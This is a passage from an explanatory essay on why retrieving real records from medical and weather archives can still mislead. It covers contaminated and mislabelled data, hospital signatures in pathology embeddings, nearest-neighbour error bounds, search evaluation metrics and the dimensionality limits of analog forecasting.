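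Generated text can enter an archive without bad intent. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 31.5% for the share of US hospitals that had already put generative AI into clinical workflows, though this doesn't tell us how many records contain generated text. The paper gives the example of a patient with a subtle collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly read "no acute findings". Those reports stay in the patient's record, so a system that later retrieves the patient as a similar case would return a model's omission as part of a real history.

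He and colleagues also trained language models on radiology reports for several generations, each learning only from the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. This is a worst case, since real archives still contain plenty of human writing, and mixing in real data with quality filtering preserved much of the diversity. But it suggests that contamination would first erode records of rare findings, for which a doctor most needs a good precedent.

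Some archives have no known origin. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how it was collected. According to QUT (2026), the Australian university where the study's lead author works, both datasets scored 0 out of 9 on provenance. They contain thousands of duplicated patients and suspiciously few missing values. Gibson and colleagues nonetheless found 125 published studies with prediction models built on these datasets, and evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice.

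Returning records verbatim can help users spot false ones, depending on the type of record. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes another Kaggle collection, supposedly of stroke patients' faces, that includes Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. A doctor who received that photograph as the most similar patient would notice, but an invented row with an age, a body mass index and a smoking status looks the same as a real one.

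### Real patches from the wrong place

An authentic record can still be attributed to the wrong location. Some AI agents examine a tissue slide by requesting magnified views of particular locations. If the software converts the coordinates wrongly, the agent receives an image of real tissue from a different location, and may describe the tissue correctly but attribute it to the location it requested. *Can an Agent Trust Its Own Zoom?* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, PyraFault, and a verifier called ZoomTrace.

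PyraFault contains 3.06 million examples from 2,200 cases in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. Each example has a context image about 4 millimetres across, a magnified patch about a quarter of a millimetre across, and a claimed location for the patch within the context. In the test set, one claim in eight is correct. The other seven-eighths are divided equally among seven faults:

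- The patch comes from slightly beside the claimed location (a quarter of a patch width to six widths away).
- It comes from elsewhere in the context image, either at random or from a spot chosen to look similar.
- It comes from outside the context image on the same slide, again either an ordinary patch or a lookalike.
- It comes from a different slide, with the same two variants.

ZoomTrace estimates where the patch came from before it uses the claim. It shrinks the patch to the resolution of the context image, compares the patch's embedding with those of 961 overlapping windows, and keeps the ten most similar windows. For each of these, it matches small details between the patch and the window, then computes the share of matches that fit a single consistent shift, rotation and distortion. It selects the window with the highest share, *s*₁, and uses the fit to locate the patch more precisely.

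In repetitive tissue, a good match may mean little, because another place might match almost as well. ZoomTrace therefore takes the best share among the retrieved windows that do not overlap the winner, *s*₂, and computes a reliability

*r* = max(0, 1 − *s*₂/*s*₁)

If the winner scores 0.8 and its best rival 0.2, the reliability is 0.75. If the rival scores 0.7, the reliability drops to about 0.13. ZoomTrace uses the claim only after calculating the reliability. It abstains if the reliability is below about 0.5. Otherwise, it accepts the claim if the estimated and claimed locations are within about 0.39 patch widths (100 micrometres) of each other, and reports a mismatch if they are further apart.

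Wang and colleagues also tried comparing the patch only with the tissue at the claimed location. By one measure, this shortcut separated right from wrong claims about as well as the full comparison, and it took less computation. But 1.44% of the wrong claims in the calibration data got a perfect score, and the researchers allowed a verifier to accept at most 1% of wrong claims. Even the strictest threshold would have let too many through, so the shortcut could not be used to accept any claims. It also can't show where a misplaced patch came from.

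ZoomTrace reached an AUROC of 0.987, which means that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 98.7% of the time. But the AUROC includes the cases on which ZoomTrace would abstain. At the calibrated threshold, it decided only 34% of the test items. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect claims) on those items was 98.5%.

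The 34% partly reflects the test mix. ZoomTrace decided about 67% of the time when the true source was inside the context image, and between 0.8% and 1.9% of the time when it was outside. The test items are split evenly between the two types, which gives 34% overall. The figure should be closer to two-thirds in software that usually returns the right patch.

Abstaining is sensible when the true source is not in the image, but the system's designer must then decide whether to accept undecided patches. Accepting them lets through nearly every patch from another slide, while blocking them also rejects about a third of the correct patches.

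These errors can mislead agents that use the patches. In 78 tasks, the agent Claude Code gave the right verdict 99% of the time with correct views and 52% with misplaced ones. ZoomTrace raised the 52% to 58% at the calibrated threshold, and to 76% when it withheld every view whose estimated location disagreed with the claim, even if the estimate was unreliable. Another agent, Codex, stayed at 99% throughout.

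ZoomTrace did not transfer well to CAMELYON16, a different slide collection. After recalibration there, it decided only 1.3% of the items and was no better than chance on those. Much of the problem was in the retrieval step, which found a window close to the true source for 82% of correctly labelled patches from TCGA but only 36% from CAMELYON16. With the old thresholds, ZoomTrace decided 17.5% of the items with 98.3% balanced accuracy, but without the 1% limit on false acceptances. The faults in PyraFault are also artificial, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real software misplaces a patch.

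### Records from the wrong patient

ZoomTrace assumes the context image is correctly labelled, so if a laboratory has filed the whole slide under the wrong name, every patch on it will pass. Lohr, Hellwig and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of sample annotation errors in gene expression datasets*, looked for such mix-ups in gene profiles by comparing each patient's recorded sex with the sex indicated by their genes. The gene *XIST* is active in women and silent in men, while certain genes on the Y chromosome show the reverse. The recorded sex was wrong for 54 of 4,913 patients (1.1%), and 18 of the 45 public datasets had at least one error. The true rate of mix-ups is probably at least double, because the method misses swaps between two people of the same sex.

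They traced one error in their own lung cancer data. A patient recorded as male had a female profile, so they went back to his stored tissue, confirmed it was male, and measured it again. The new profile had a correlation of only 0.46 with the old one, while the old one had a correlation of 0.99 with the profile of a woman in the same dataset. The laboratory had apparently measured the woman's sample twice and filed one result under the man's name. A retrieval system using this archive would have returned a real measurement of the woman's tumour with the man's diagnosis and survival time.

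A later and larger analysis, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, estimates that 2% of human samples have the wrong sex label and that 52% of studies contain at least one. Clinical laboratories seem to do better. *Genetic sex validation for sample tracking in next-generation sequencing clinical testing* reports disagreement for 110 of 25,015 samples, or 0.44%. These rates are low for a single record, but they add up when a system returns several. If a share *e* of the archive belongs to the wrong patient, and such records come up as often as others, the chance that at least one of *k* results is wrong is

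1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

With *e* = 2% and three results, this is about 6%.

Even a correctly filed slide can contain someone else's tissue, carried over on a badly cleaned tool or in a shared water bath. Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, cite studies that found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of one square millimetre. A fragment that size has room for about 330 patches of the size in the liver dataset, and an archive would store all of them under the wrong patient. Pathologists learn to recognise and ignore these fragments, and only about 0.4% of them pose a high risk of misdiagnosis. But a pathologist who sees one retrieved patch without the rest of its slide has much less information for judging whether the tissue is a contaminant.

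### Wrong labels

Users often want the label more than the image, and labels are less reliable. In the largest collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) checked the labels of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, by having the language model GPT-5.4 reread 24,434 of the reports. The two sets of labels agreed 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% of the time for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes, which matter for staging lung cancer). Radiologists reviewed 99 of the lymphadenopathy disagreements and judged GPT-5.4 correct in 91. If that sample is typical, nearly a fifth of the lymphadenopathy labels contradict the reports they came from. The study didn't measure how often the reports themselves were wrong, because nobody looked at the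 scans again.

The figures are worse for skin disease. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had 933 medically knowledgeable crowd workers examine Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs with captions from two online atlases. They found label errors in 32% of the images, near-duplicates in 21% and off-topic pictures in 4%. The 32% is somewhat uncertain, since the workers agreed less about labels than about the other two problems. The best of the automatic cleaning methods they compared in detail was only slightly better than guessing at finding wrong labels, with an AUROC of 58% against 50%.

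A retrieval system that returns records verbatim also returns any wrong labels they contain. A wrong label is false even of its own record, so this error differs from retrieving a record that doesn't match the query. Near-duplicates can make the error harder to notice, because three similar cases with the same diagnosis look like independent support but may be copies of one photograph with one mistaken caption.

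### Altered values and bad measurements

Archives often process their records before anyone searches them. For example, the images in NCT-CRC-HE-100K, a widely used set of 100,000 patches of bowel tissue, have compression artefacts, according to *STARC-9* (2025). Their colours have also been standardised, according to *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026). A returned patch therefore shows colours that no scanner recorded. This is harmless if the user knows about it, but a search system can easily drop that information.

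Correcting measured data is sometimes better than leaving it raw. In spatial transcriptomics, RNA leaks from one spot to its neighbours before the instrument captures it. Ni, Prasad and colleagues (2022), in *SpotClean adjusts for spot swapping in spatial transcriptomics data*, measured the leak by placing human and mouse tissue side by side. At least 10–15% of the RNA readings came from the wrong spot, counting only human RNA in mouse spots and mouse RNA in human spots. In a breast cancer sample, over 13% of the spots looked malignant in the raw data but not after correction. However, the correction uses a statistical model, so the corrected profile is an estimate. Whoever builds the archive has to choose between values that an instrument recorded and values that are probably closer to the truth. The biologist from the liver example can be sure that an instrument recorded those 3,467 numbers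 at one spot, but not that all the RNA came from the cells there.

Zeros in a measured profile are also ambiguous. In a brain dataset described in *Spatially orthogonal factor models for spatial transcriptomics and remote sensing data* (2026), only 14,638 of 33,538 genes showed activity in at least 20 spots. Some of the others were inactive, but instruments often miss RNA that is present, an error known as dropout. A returned profile may therefore omit active genes even if nobody has removed any data.

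Slides have faults such as folds, air bubbles and pen marks. In *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence*, software rated the usability of patches at 0.93 out of 1 on average in one prostate collection, but only 0.73 in TCGA's prostate slides, where ink spoiled many regions. Unlike a missing gene, most of these faults are visible to a viewer.

### Checks on provenance

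Each of the usual checks covers only some of these faults:

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier for every record | Broken links, and two records confused with each other in the database | A specimen that someone mislabelled before the record existed |
| Content hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes | Any later change to the file, even to one pixel | A file that was wrong or synthetic when someone computed the hash |
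| Audit trail of who did what to the record | Undisclosed corrections, relabelling and missing steps | Steps that nobody logged, and false entries |
| Genetic comparison with another sample from the same patient | Swapped or mislabelled specimens | Wrong diagnoses and wrong locations within the specimen |
| Second reading of the reports | Labels that contradict the report | Reports that contradict the image |

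Identifiers are the easiest of these to overrate. Every DICOM file has a unique one, but according to the DICOM standard (2022), this group of fields specifies nothing about the real-world object the file represents. A synthetic X-ray can therefore have a valid identifier.

The genetic check is the most direct test of the link to a patient. *Genotyping from targeted NGS data based on a small set of SNPs* describes a test that compares a few inherited DNA variants across 1,154 sequencing files from leukaemia patients. The test took about three hours of computing and found one mislabelled sample and three swaps. But it needs genetic data and a second sample from the patient, which most image archives don't have.

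Shahriyar and colleagues tested a registry that records whether independent evidence supports the claim that an image came from a real examination, separately from any judgement about the pixels. In a small demonstration with eight X-rays, it rejected every unsupported claim and still admitted synthetic images declared as training data. Adding pixel checks only reduced the number of verified real examinations it accepted, from four out of four to two. When records moved between archives, a permissive import program marked those that had lost their verification as trusted, while a program that checked hashes marked them "unknown". The perfect score is unsurprising because the registry rejects unsupported claims by rule, and the registry depends on the evidence suppliers being trustworthy. But the rule can be applied equally well to images from previously unseen generators, which was not true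 of the pixel classifier.

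## When a real example is the wrong example

Even if an archive has none of these faults, and every record is authentic, correctly filed and correctly labelled, a search can still return the wrong record. The argument for retrieval also depends on premise 2, that a record similar to the query has the same answer. An old theorem shows how often this premise can fail even when the match is as close as possible.

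### The error of a perfect match

*Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) analysed the simplest kind of retrieval system, which gives a query the label of the nearest record. Suppose the only labels are benign and malignant. Let *p* be the share of malignant cases among all cases with the same features as the query (the same embedding, or whatever else the system compares).

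If *p* is known, always choosing the more common label is wrong with probability *r*, the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and no rule that uses only these features can do better.

Now give the nearest-neighbour system an unlimited archive. The nearest record then has practically the same features as the query, so it is also malignant with probability *p*. The query's true label and the record's label are independent draws from the same distribution. They differ if one is malignant and the other benign, which happens with probability

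*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*r*(1 − *r*)

Let *R* be the average of *r* over all queries, which is the lowest error that any rule can achieve. Cover and Hart proved that

*R* ≤ nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2*R*(1 − *R*)

The lower limit holds because *r* is at most one half, so 2*r*(1 − *r*) is at least *r*. The upper limit holds because the average of *r*² is at least *R*².

The error reaches the upper limit when the uncertainty is the same everywhere. If the less likely label has a 10% chance of being correct in every case, the best rule errs 10% of the time, and the label of the nearest real case is wrong 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The error reaches the lower limit when every case is either certain or a coin toss. If 80% of cases are certain and 20% are coin tosses, the best rule again errs 10% of the time, and so does the nearest neighbour, because any rule is wrong on half of the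 coin tosses.

This usually favours retrieval, because a single neighbour at most doubles the best possible error. But a system can still return an authentic, correctly labelled and perfectly similar record and be wrong almost one time in five. Medical features normally leave some uncertainty. Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, point out that pathologists cannot reliably separate some of these tumours by appearance. Two patients with matching histories may also develop very different illnesses.

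Suppose we replace the archive with a perfect generator, which outputs "malignant" with probability *p* whenever it receives these features. Its output is also an independent draw from the same distribution, so it too is wrong 18% of the time. The retrieved label, unlike the generated one, was true of somebody, but that doesn't make it more likely to be right about the query. Likewise, for the liver patch, a gene profile retrieved from an unlimited archive and a perfectly generated one would on average be equally far from the profile an instrument would have measured in the query tissue.

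Archives are limited and generators are imperfect, so either can be more accurate in practice. Testing is needed to find out which, because a real record is not necessarily the more accurate prediction.

Returning several records and taking a majority vote reduces errors. With 10% uncertainty everywhere, a vote among three neighbours is wrong about 12.2% of the time, and a vote among five about 10.7%, which is close to the best possible. A vote among five outputs of the perfect generator would be equally accurate.

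### What an embedding treats as similar

Irrelevant features do no harm in an unlimited archive, because the nearest record matches the query in every feature. In a real archive, the search has to weigh differences against each other, and the embedding determines how much each one counts. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 0 for benign tissue and 1 for tumour, and the second is 0 for hospital A's stain and 2 for hospital B's. If the query is a tumour patch from hospital A, it is 2 units from a tumour patch from hospital B but only 1 unit from a benign patch from hospital A. If the archive holds only those two records, the search returns the benign one.

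Embeddings have this problem because most pathology foundation models are trained on images with no labels to indicate which differences matter. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains that this training rewards a model for representing any structure that recurs in the data. A laboratory's way of cutting, staining and scanning tissue recurs on all its slides, so the model learns it along with the biology.

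A search can match slides on biological similarities that are irrelevant to the pathologist's question. Kalra, Tizhoosh and colleagues (2019), in *Pan-Cancer Diagnostic Consensus Through Searching Archival Histopathology Images Using Artificial Intelligence*, searched almost 30,000 slides from TCGA with the search engine Yottixel. Gland-forming cancers of the colon, lung, stomach and breast often matched one another. So did aggressive tumours from different parts of the body, possibly because many of them contain dead tissue. These tumours do look alike, but a pathologist tracing the origin of a metastasis needs a match from the right organ.

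Other similarities have nothing to do with biology. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kidney tumour slide with prominent pen marks. One of the five slides that the foundation model CHIEF returned for it showed a lung tumour. The pen marks may have caused this, but one example is not enough to show that they did.

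### Hospital signatures

The best-documented irrelevant feature is the hospital. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they counted how many of the 50 nearest neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. For nine of the ten models, more neighbours shared the centre than the cancer type. For the exception, Virchow2, neighbours with the same cancer type outnumbered those from the same centre by only 1.2 to 1. A simple classifier using the embeddings of another model, Phikon-v2, could identify the centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

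They also traced which centres the neighbours that led to wrong answers came from. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the query's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours, so these were mostly tissue from the same hospital with a different disease.

Later measurements use a different index. It counts only neighbours with the right tissue from another hospital and neighbours with the wrong tissue from the same hospital, and gives the first group's share of the total. A perfect model would score 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 models. Even together, standardising the colours and correcting the embeddings did not fully remove the drop in performance between hospitals. The problem also occurs with skin tissue. *Benchmarking histopathology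 foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) reports that the embeddings of one model, PLIP, cluster strongly by hospital.

Grisi and colleagues pointed out that this index ignores many patches because their nearest neighbours include neither the same tissue from another hospital nor different tissue from the same hospital. They instead computed a margin for every patch, which compares its average distance to the five nearest patches of the first kind with its average distance to the five nearest of the second. If the patches from the same hospital are closer, the hospital affects the distances more than the tissue does.

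They tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 patches of lymph nodes, some with breast cancer metastases. The share of patches for which the hospital mattered at least as much as the biology ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. For DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs, the share was 35%, lower than for 12 of the 20 pathology models. Specialised training had apparently made many models better at recognising hospitals but only slightly better at recognising tumours.

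These figures overstate the danger for an ordinary search, because the margin leaves out patches that share both the tissue and the hospital with the query. Those patches usually rank first, and in a typical ranking the first patch that the margin does include appeared only at about position 149. A vote among the nearest neighbours therefore still distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%.

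So a hospital's signature poses relatively little risk when the hospital searches its own large archive. The risk is greater when the archive has few cases with the correct diagnosis from the query's hospital. Suppose a network of hospitals shares an archive to which a cancer centre contributes mostly malignant slides and local clinics contribute mostly benign ones. A benign slide from the cancer centre may then retrieve malignant slides simply because they come from the same hospital.

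Further training can reduce hospital signatures. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models to be less sensitive to staining and scanners, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the main clusters in Phikon-v2's embeddings of the lymph node patches partly followed the hospitals and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained tumour. Patches from three hospitals with the same scanner formed a single group, while those from two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate group for each hospital, so at least some of the signature probably came from the scanner. After fine-tuning, the clusters followed the tumours and were almost unrelated to the hospitals, even though the fine-tuning data included none of these five hospitals.

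The method works better for some models than others. On the lymph node patches, the older model Phikon improved only from 0.01 to 0.24. It is also unclear how much the improvement helps an ordinary search. The study tested nearest-neighbour classification on 16 datasets, and the average score of the ten models rose only from 80.1 to 80.7. Hospital and disease may not conflict as strongly in those datasets as in the lymph node test, but the result suggests that most of the remaining errors have other causes.

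### When to count a search as correct

To test a search engine, researchers usually take each slide in turn as the query, hide that patient's other slides, and compare the labels of the results with the query's label. They then have to decide how many results need to match.

Much of the computer vision literature uses top-*n* accuracy, which counts a search as a success if any one of the first *n* results has the right label. This flatters a system because a long list often contains a right answer by chance. If a share *s* of a large archive has the right label, *n* random records include at least one of them with probability

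1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With five equally common diagnoses, *s* is 20%. A system that ignored the query and returned random slides would have a top-5 accuracy of 67% and a top-10 accuracy of 89%. If it were scored on the most frequent diagnosis among its results instead, its accuracy would be 20%.

Kalra and colleagues searched frozen tissue slides across all organs and reported how often at least one of the top ten results was correct and how often a majority were. For tumours of connective and other supporting tissue, the figures were 56% and 11%. For melanomas, they were 84% and 29%. In more than half of the melanoma searches, then, the list contained a correct case but correct cases were not in the majority, and a user would not know which results were correct.

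Top-*n* accuracy is still a reasonable measure if the pathologist only wants a list of diagnoses to consider and will order further tests to choose between them. Roesel and colleagues have roughly this use in mind. They searched 137 salivary gland tumours of 12 types with four models. With the best model, the first result had the right type for 62.5% of queries, and at least one of the first five did for 81.3% (with every type weighted equally).

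Majority voting introduces its own bias against rare diseases. Kalra and colleagues' archive had 49 frozen slides of uterine carcinosarcoma, a rare cancer of the womb. When they searched only gynaecological tumours, a vote among three results was right for 16% of these slides, and a vote among 20 was right for 2%, because more common tumours filled the list. For ovarian cancer, which had 1,184 slides, the vote was right about 99% of the time regardless of how many results were counted. Overall accuracy would mostly reflect the common cancers, so many studies use the macro-averaged F1 score. For each label, the F1 score combines the share of the system's assignments that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. Macro-averaging then gives every label equal weight.

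### Tests of histology search

The results in 2024 were poor. In *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models*, Alfasly, Alabtah and colleagues (2024) searched 11,444 TCGA slides covering 23 organs and 117 cancer subtypes, without training the models for the task. The macro-averaged F1 score for a vote among five results was 27% with Yottixel's original network and 40% to 42% with the foundation models UNI, Virchow and GigaPath.

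The averages obscure large differences between organs. With UNI, the score was 0.76 for kidneys and 0.20 for lungs. Every model scored exactly 0.50 for the prostate and exactly 0.33 for the liver. These scores would be expected if there were two prostate subtypes and three liver subtypes and the vote always chose the most common one. In that case, a search could appear to work reasonably well on prostate slides without ever identifying the rarer subtype.

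Lahr, Alfasly and colleagues (2024) compared four search engines and several variants in *Analysis and Validation of Image Search Engines in Histopathology*. The best average F1 score for a vote among five search results was about 70% on three of the Mayo Clinic's own datasets and 56% on three public ones. They concluded that the accuracy was still too low for clinical use. Yottixel and its variants performed best, but the study came from the laboratory of Hamid Tizhoosh, who helped design Yottixel. Wang, Zhu and colleagues later also found Yottixel more accurate than its competitor RetCCL, while Liu, Wally and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives*, found RetCCL more accurate on breast and lymph node slides. The versions of Yottixel used different networks to compute the embeddings, which may explain some of the disagreement.

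These two more recent studies each introduced a new system. PathSearch, from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, summarises each slide in 16 short codes and one overall embedding trained to match the pathologist's report. CLEAR-WSI, from Liu and colleagues, trains a classifier to predict the diagnosis and uses the classifier's internal summary of the slide as the embedding. It then discards any result whose predicted diagnosis differs from the query's.

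| Study | Task | Labels | Measure | Best automatic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfasly and colleagues | Cancer subtypes in 23 organs | 117 | Macro F1, vote among five | 42% |
| Lahr and colleagues | Lymph node metastases | 2 | Macro F1, vote among five | 76% |
| Lahr and colleagues | Breast lesions in broad groups | 3 | Macro F1, vote among five | 60% |
| Lahr and colleagues | Prostate cancer grades | 6 | Macro F1, vote among five | 36% |
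| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Lung, kidney and breast cancer types | 7 | Accuracy, vote among five | 92% |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Lymph node metastases | 2 | Accuracy, vote among five | 84% |
| Liu and colleagues | Lymph node metastases | 2 | Share of five results with the right label | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | Breast lesions in broad groups | 3 | Share of five results with the right label | 71% |
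| Liu and colleagues | Breast lesions in detail | 7 | Share of five results with the right label | 47% |

Both tests used TCGA slides, but most of the rise from 42% to 92% probably comes from an easier task. PathSearch had to distinguish seven types of cancer in three organs that look quite different, while the earlier test required identifying fine subtypes within each organ. On PathSearch's own test, the older Yottixel reached 89.6% with a newer foundation model, only 2.4 percentage points less than PathSearch.

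The effect of the task is clearest in the breast slides tested by Liu and colleagues, who used the same 87 test slides with broad and fine labels. With the labels benign, atypical and malignant, 71% of the results matched. Only 47% matched when the benign and atypical groups were split into five finer diagnoses and the malignant group into two. The finer labels are often the ones that matter, because two lesions in the same broad group may need different treatment.

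Extra results also help less reliably than the theory predicts, since it assumes that the fifth neighbour is as close as the first. On ovarian cancer subtypes, PathSearch was right 75.8% of the time with the nearest slide and 82.7% with a vote among the nearest five. On a test that sorted 231 liver cancer slides by risk, voting lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 81.0%.

A rare disease does not always lead to a bad match, because a single other example can be enough if the tumour looks distinctive. Roesel and colleagues' archive contained only two melanomas, and all four models returned the other melanoma first when given either one. The archive also contained two basal cell adenocarcinomas, but no model returned the other one first for either of them.

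### What a mismatch looks like

A mismatched real image has none of the visible flaws that might reveal a bad generated one. Its cells are sharp and a laboratory applied its stain, so software that checks whether an image is realistic would correctly accept it. A hospital signature may make the mismatch even more convincing, because a wrong match from the same hospital has the colours and texture that the pathologist sees every day.

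Wang, Zhu and colleagues show several examples. In one, CHIEF was given a lymph node slide with no visible tumour, and three of the five real slides it returned showed cancer that had spread. Such a match can look reasonable because a small metastasis takes up little of a slide, so two slides can be similar almost everywhere and still need opposite diagnoses. Radiology has the same problem when a system retrieves the report of an abnormal chest X-ray for a normal one.

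CLEAR-WSI's filter makes agreement among the results weaker evidence that they are right, though users might reasonably rely on it. If the classifier mistakes a benign query slide for a malignant one, the filter discards the archive slides that the classifier called benign and keeps those it called malignant. The results then agree largely because the software selected them for agreement. When Liu and colleagues gave the filter the query's true diagnosis instead of the predicted one, the share of correct results on the seven breast diagnoses rose from 47% to 58%. Part of the reason it didn't rise further is that the filter still used predicted diagnoses for the archive slides.

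The similarity score is a better warning of an incorrect match, but not a strong one. With Roesel and colleagues' best model, a correct match scored higher than an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the smallest model, the figure was 65%.

Their software also shows which patches produced the match and where they lie on the slide, so the pathologist can check whether the tissue is comparable. This should expose a match based on pen marks or an unrelated part of the slide. It can't help when two different tumours look the same under H&E, because only a further test can tell them apart.

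## When the archive holds no close match

The argument for retrieval depends on premise 3, that the archive contains a close enough record, because even a perfect measure of similarity is useless without one. Weather forecasting is a good test of this premise because forecasters have long archives, must make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right.

### Lorenz's search for a matching day

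In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched for past days with nearly the same weather across the Northern Hemisphere. He wanted to see how quickly two similar states of the atmosphere drift apart, since this limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) describes the search. Lorenz represented each state by the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points. His archive held two maps a day for five years, or about 3,650 maps. Lorenz wrote that it contained "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

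A few more decades of maps would not have solved the problem. In 1994 Van den Dool estimated that forecasters would have to wait about 10³⁰ years for two flow patterns that match to within observational error over an area as large as a hemisphere. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. The climate.gov article *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* repeats his estimate.

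Such estimates come from multiplying probabilities. Suppose the weather can vary in *D* independent ways, and two random states have probability *α* of agreeing closely enough in each. The probability that they agree in all *D* is *α*ᴰ, so an archive needs about 3/*α*ᴰ independent records for a 95% chance of containing a match. If *α* is 10%, the archive needs 3,000 records when *D* is 3 and 3 × 10²⁰ when *D* is 20.

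### How close the best match will be

In practice, the size of the archive is usually fixed, and the user wants to know how good its best match will be. Platzer and colleagues derived the answer. Let *L* be the number of independent records and *d* the local dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which states near the query can differ from it. Scale the distances so that a share *r*ᵈ of all states lies within distance *r* of the query, which puts every state within a distance of 1. The probability that no record lies within *r* is then

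(1 − *r*ᵈ)ᴸ ≈ exp(−*L* · *r*ᵈ)

Integrating this over all distances gives

mean distance to the best match = Γ(1 + 1/*d*) / *L*^(1/*d*)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Here it is always between about 0.89 and 1, so the denominator affects the distance much more. With 10,000 records and two dimensions, the mean distance is 0.89/100, or about 0.009. With 20 dimensions it is 0.97/1.58, or about 0.61, so the best match is typically more than halfway to the most different state possible.

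Halving the distance means doubling *L*^(1/*d*), which takes 2ᵈ times as many records. The table shows the consequences for an archive that starts with 10,000 independent records. The third column gives the archive's coverage if any record within a distance of 0.5 is close enough.

| Local dimension | Mean distance to the best match | Queries with a record within 0.5 | Records needed to halve the mean distance |
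|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | Nearly 100% | 4 times as many |
| 13 | 0.47 | 70% | 8,192 times as many |
| 20 | 0.61 | 1% | About a million times as many |

The formula is exact only in the limit of large archives and short distances, so the lower rows are rough guides.

The middle row matches a real case. Platzer and colleagues studied five years of hourly winds over the sea around Brittany, taken from a weather model combined with observations. Each wind field has 16,380 numbers, two for each of 8,190 points, but winds at neighbouring points rise and fall together, so the local dimension averaged only about 13. A search is therefore much easier than the raw size of the data suggests. Halving the distance to the best match would still take about 41,000 years of winds, and the climate would certainly change in that time. The dimension also varied from hour to hour, mostly between 7 and 19,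 so how well the same archive covers the winds may change from one day to the next.

An archive may also have far fewer independent records than files. The five years contain about 40,000 hourly wind fields, but the wind changes so little in an hour that they are equivalent to only about 1,500 to 3,000 independent ones. The liver archive described earlier has 6,992 spots, but they also come from just three consecutive slices, so many must be nearly the same. Measuring more spots in this tissue would not show how another person's liver differs.

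When there are many dimensions, even the ranking of the results means little. The distance to the *k*th nearest record grows roughly as *k*^(1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. The 40th record is about seven times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only about 23% further away in 20. Platzer and colleagues had trouble telling which of their top wind matches was the best. Some record always ranks first, so ranking first doesn't mean that a record is close.

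### Easier matches and what they leave out

Since archives cannot grow by a factor of thousands, forecasters lower the dimension instead. All the ways of doing so discard information.

One option is to match a smaller region. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (Hu, Cervone and colleagues, 2021) describes a popular method, the analog ensemble, which searches separately for each point on the map. It takes today's computer forecast for that point, finds the most similar past forecasts over a window of about three hours, and returns the observations from those occasions. This works well for wind and solar power, but it ignores how conditions in different places are related. The best match for one town may be a day in 2015, and for the next town a day in 2018, so the combined map may show a wind pattern that never occurred, even though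 each value is an observation. Pathologists face a similar choice, because a smaller patch is easier to match but shows less of the surrounding tissue.

Another way to reduce the distance to the best match is to compare fewer variables. Weather models simulate hundreds of them, while analog ensembles usually compare a handful. Hu and colleagues warn that this gives smaller distances but not necessarily physically better matches. Suppose the weather varies in 20 independent ways and the archive holds 10,000 records. Comparing only two of those ways instead of all 20 reduces the reported distance to the best match from about 0.61 to 0.009. But the system has then picked a record at random in the other 18 respects, so the match is actually worse, even though a user who sees only the score would think it was better.

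Systems that need several matches have to discard even more dimensions. According to Platzer and colleagues, if 10 dimensions are the most that still allow one good match among 10,000 records, a system that needs 25 equally good matches can use only about 6.

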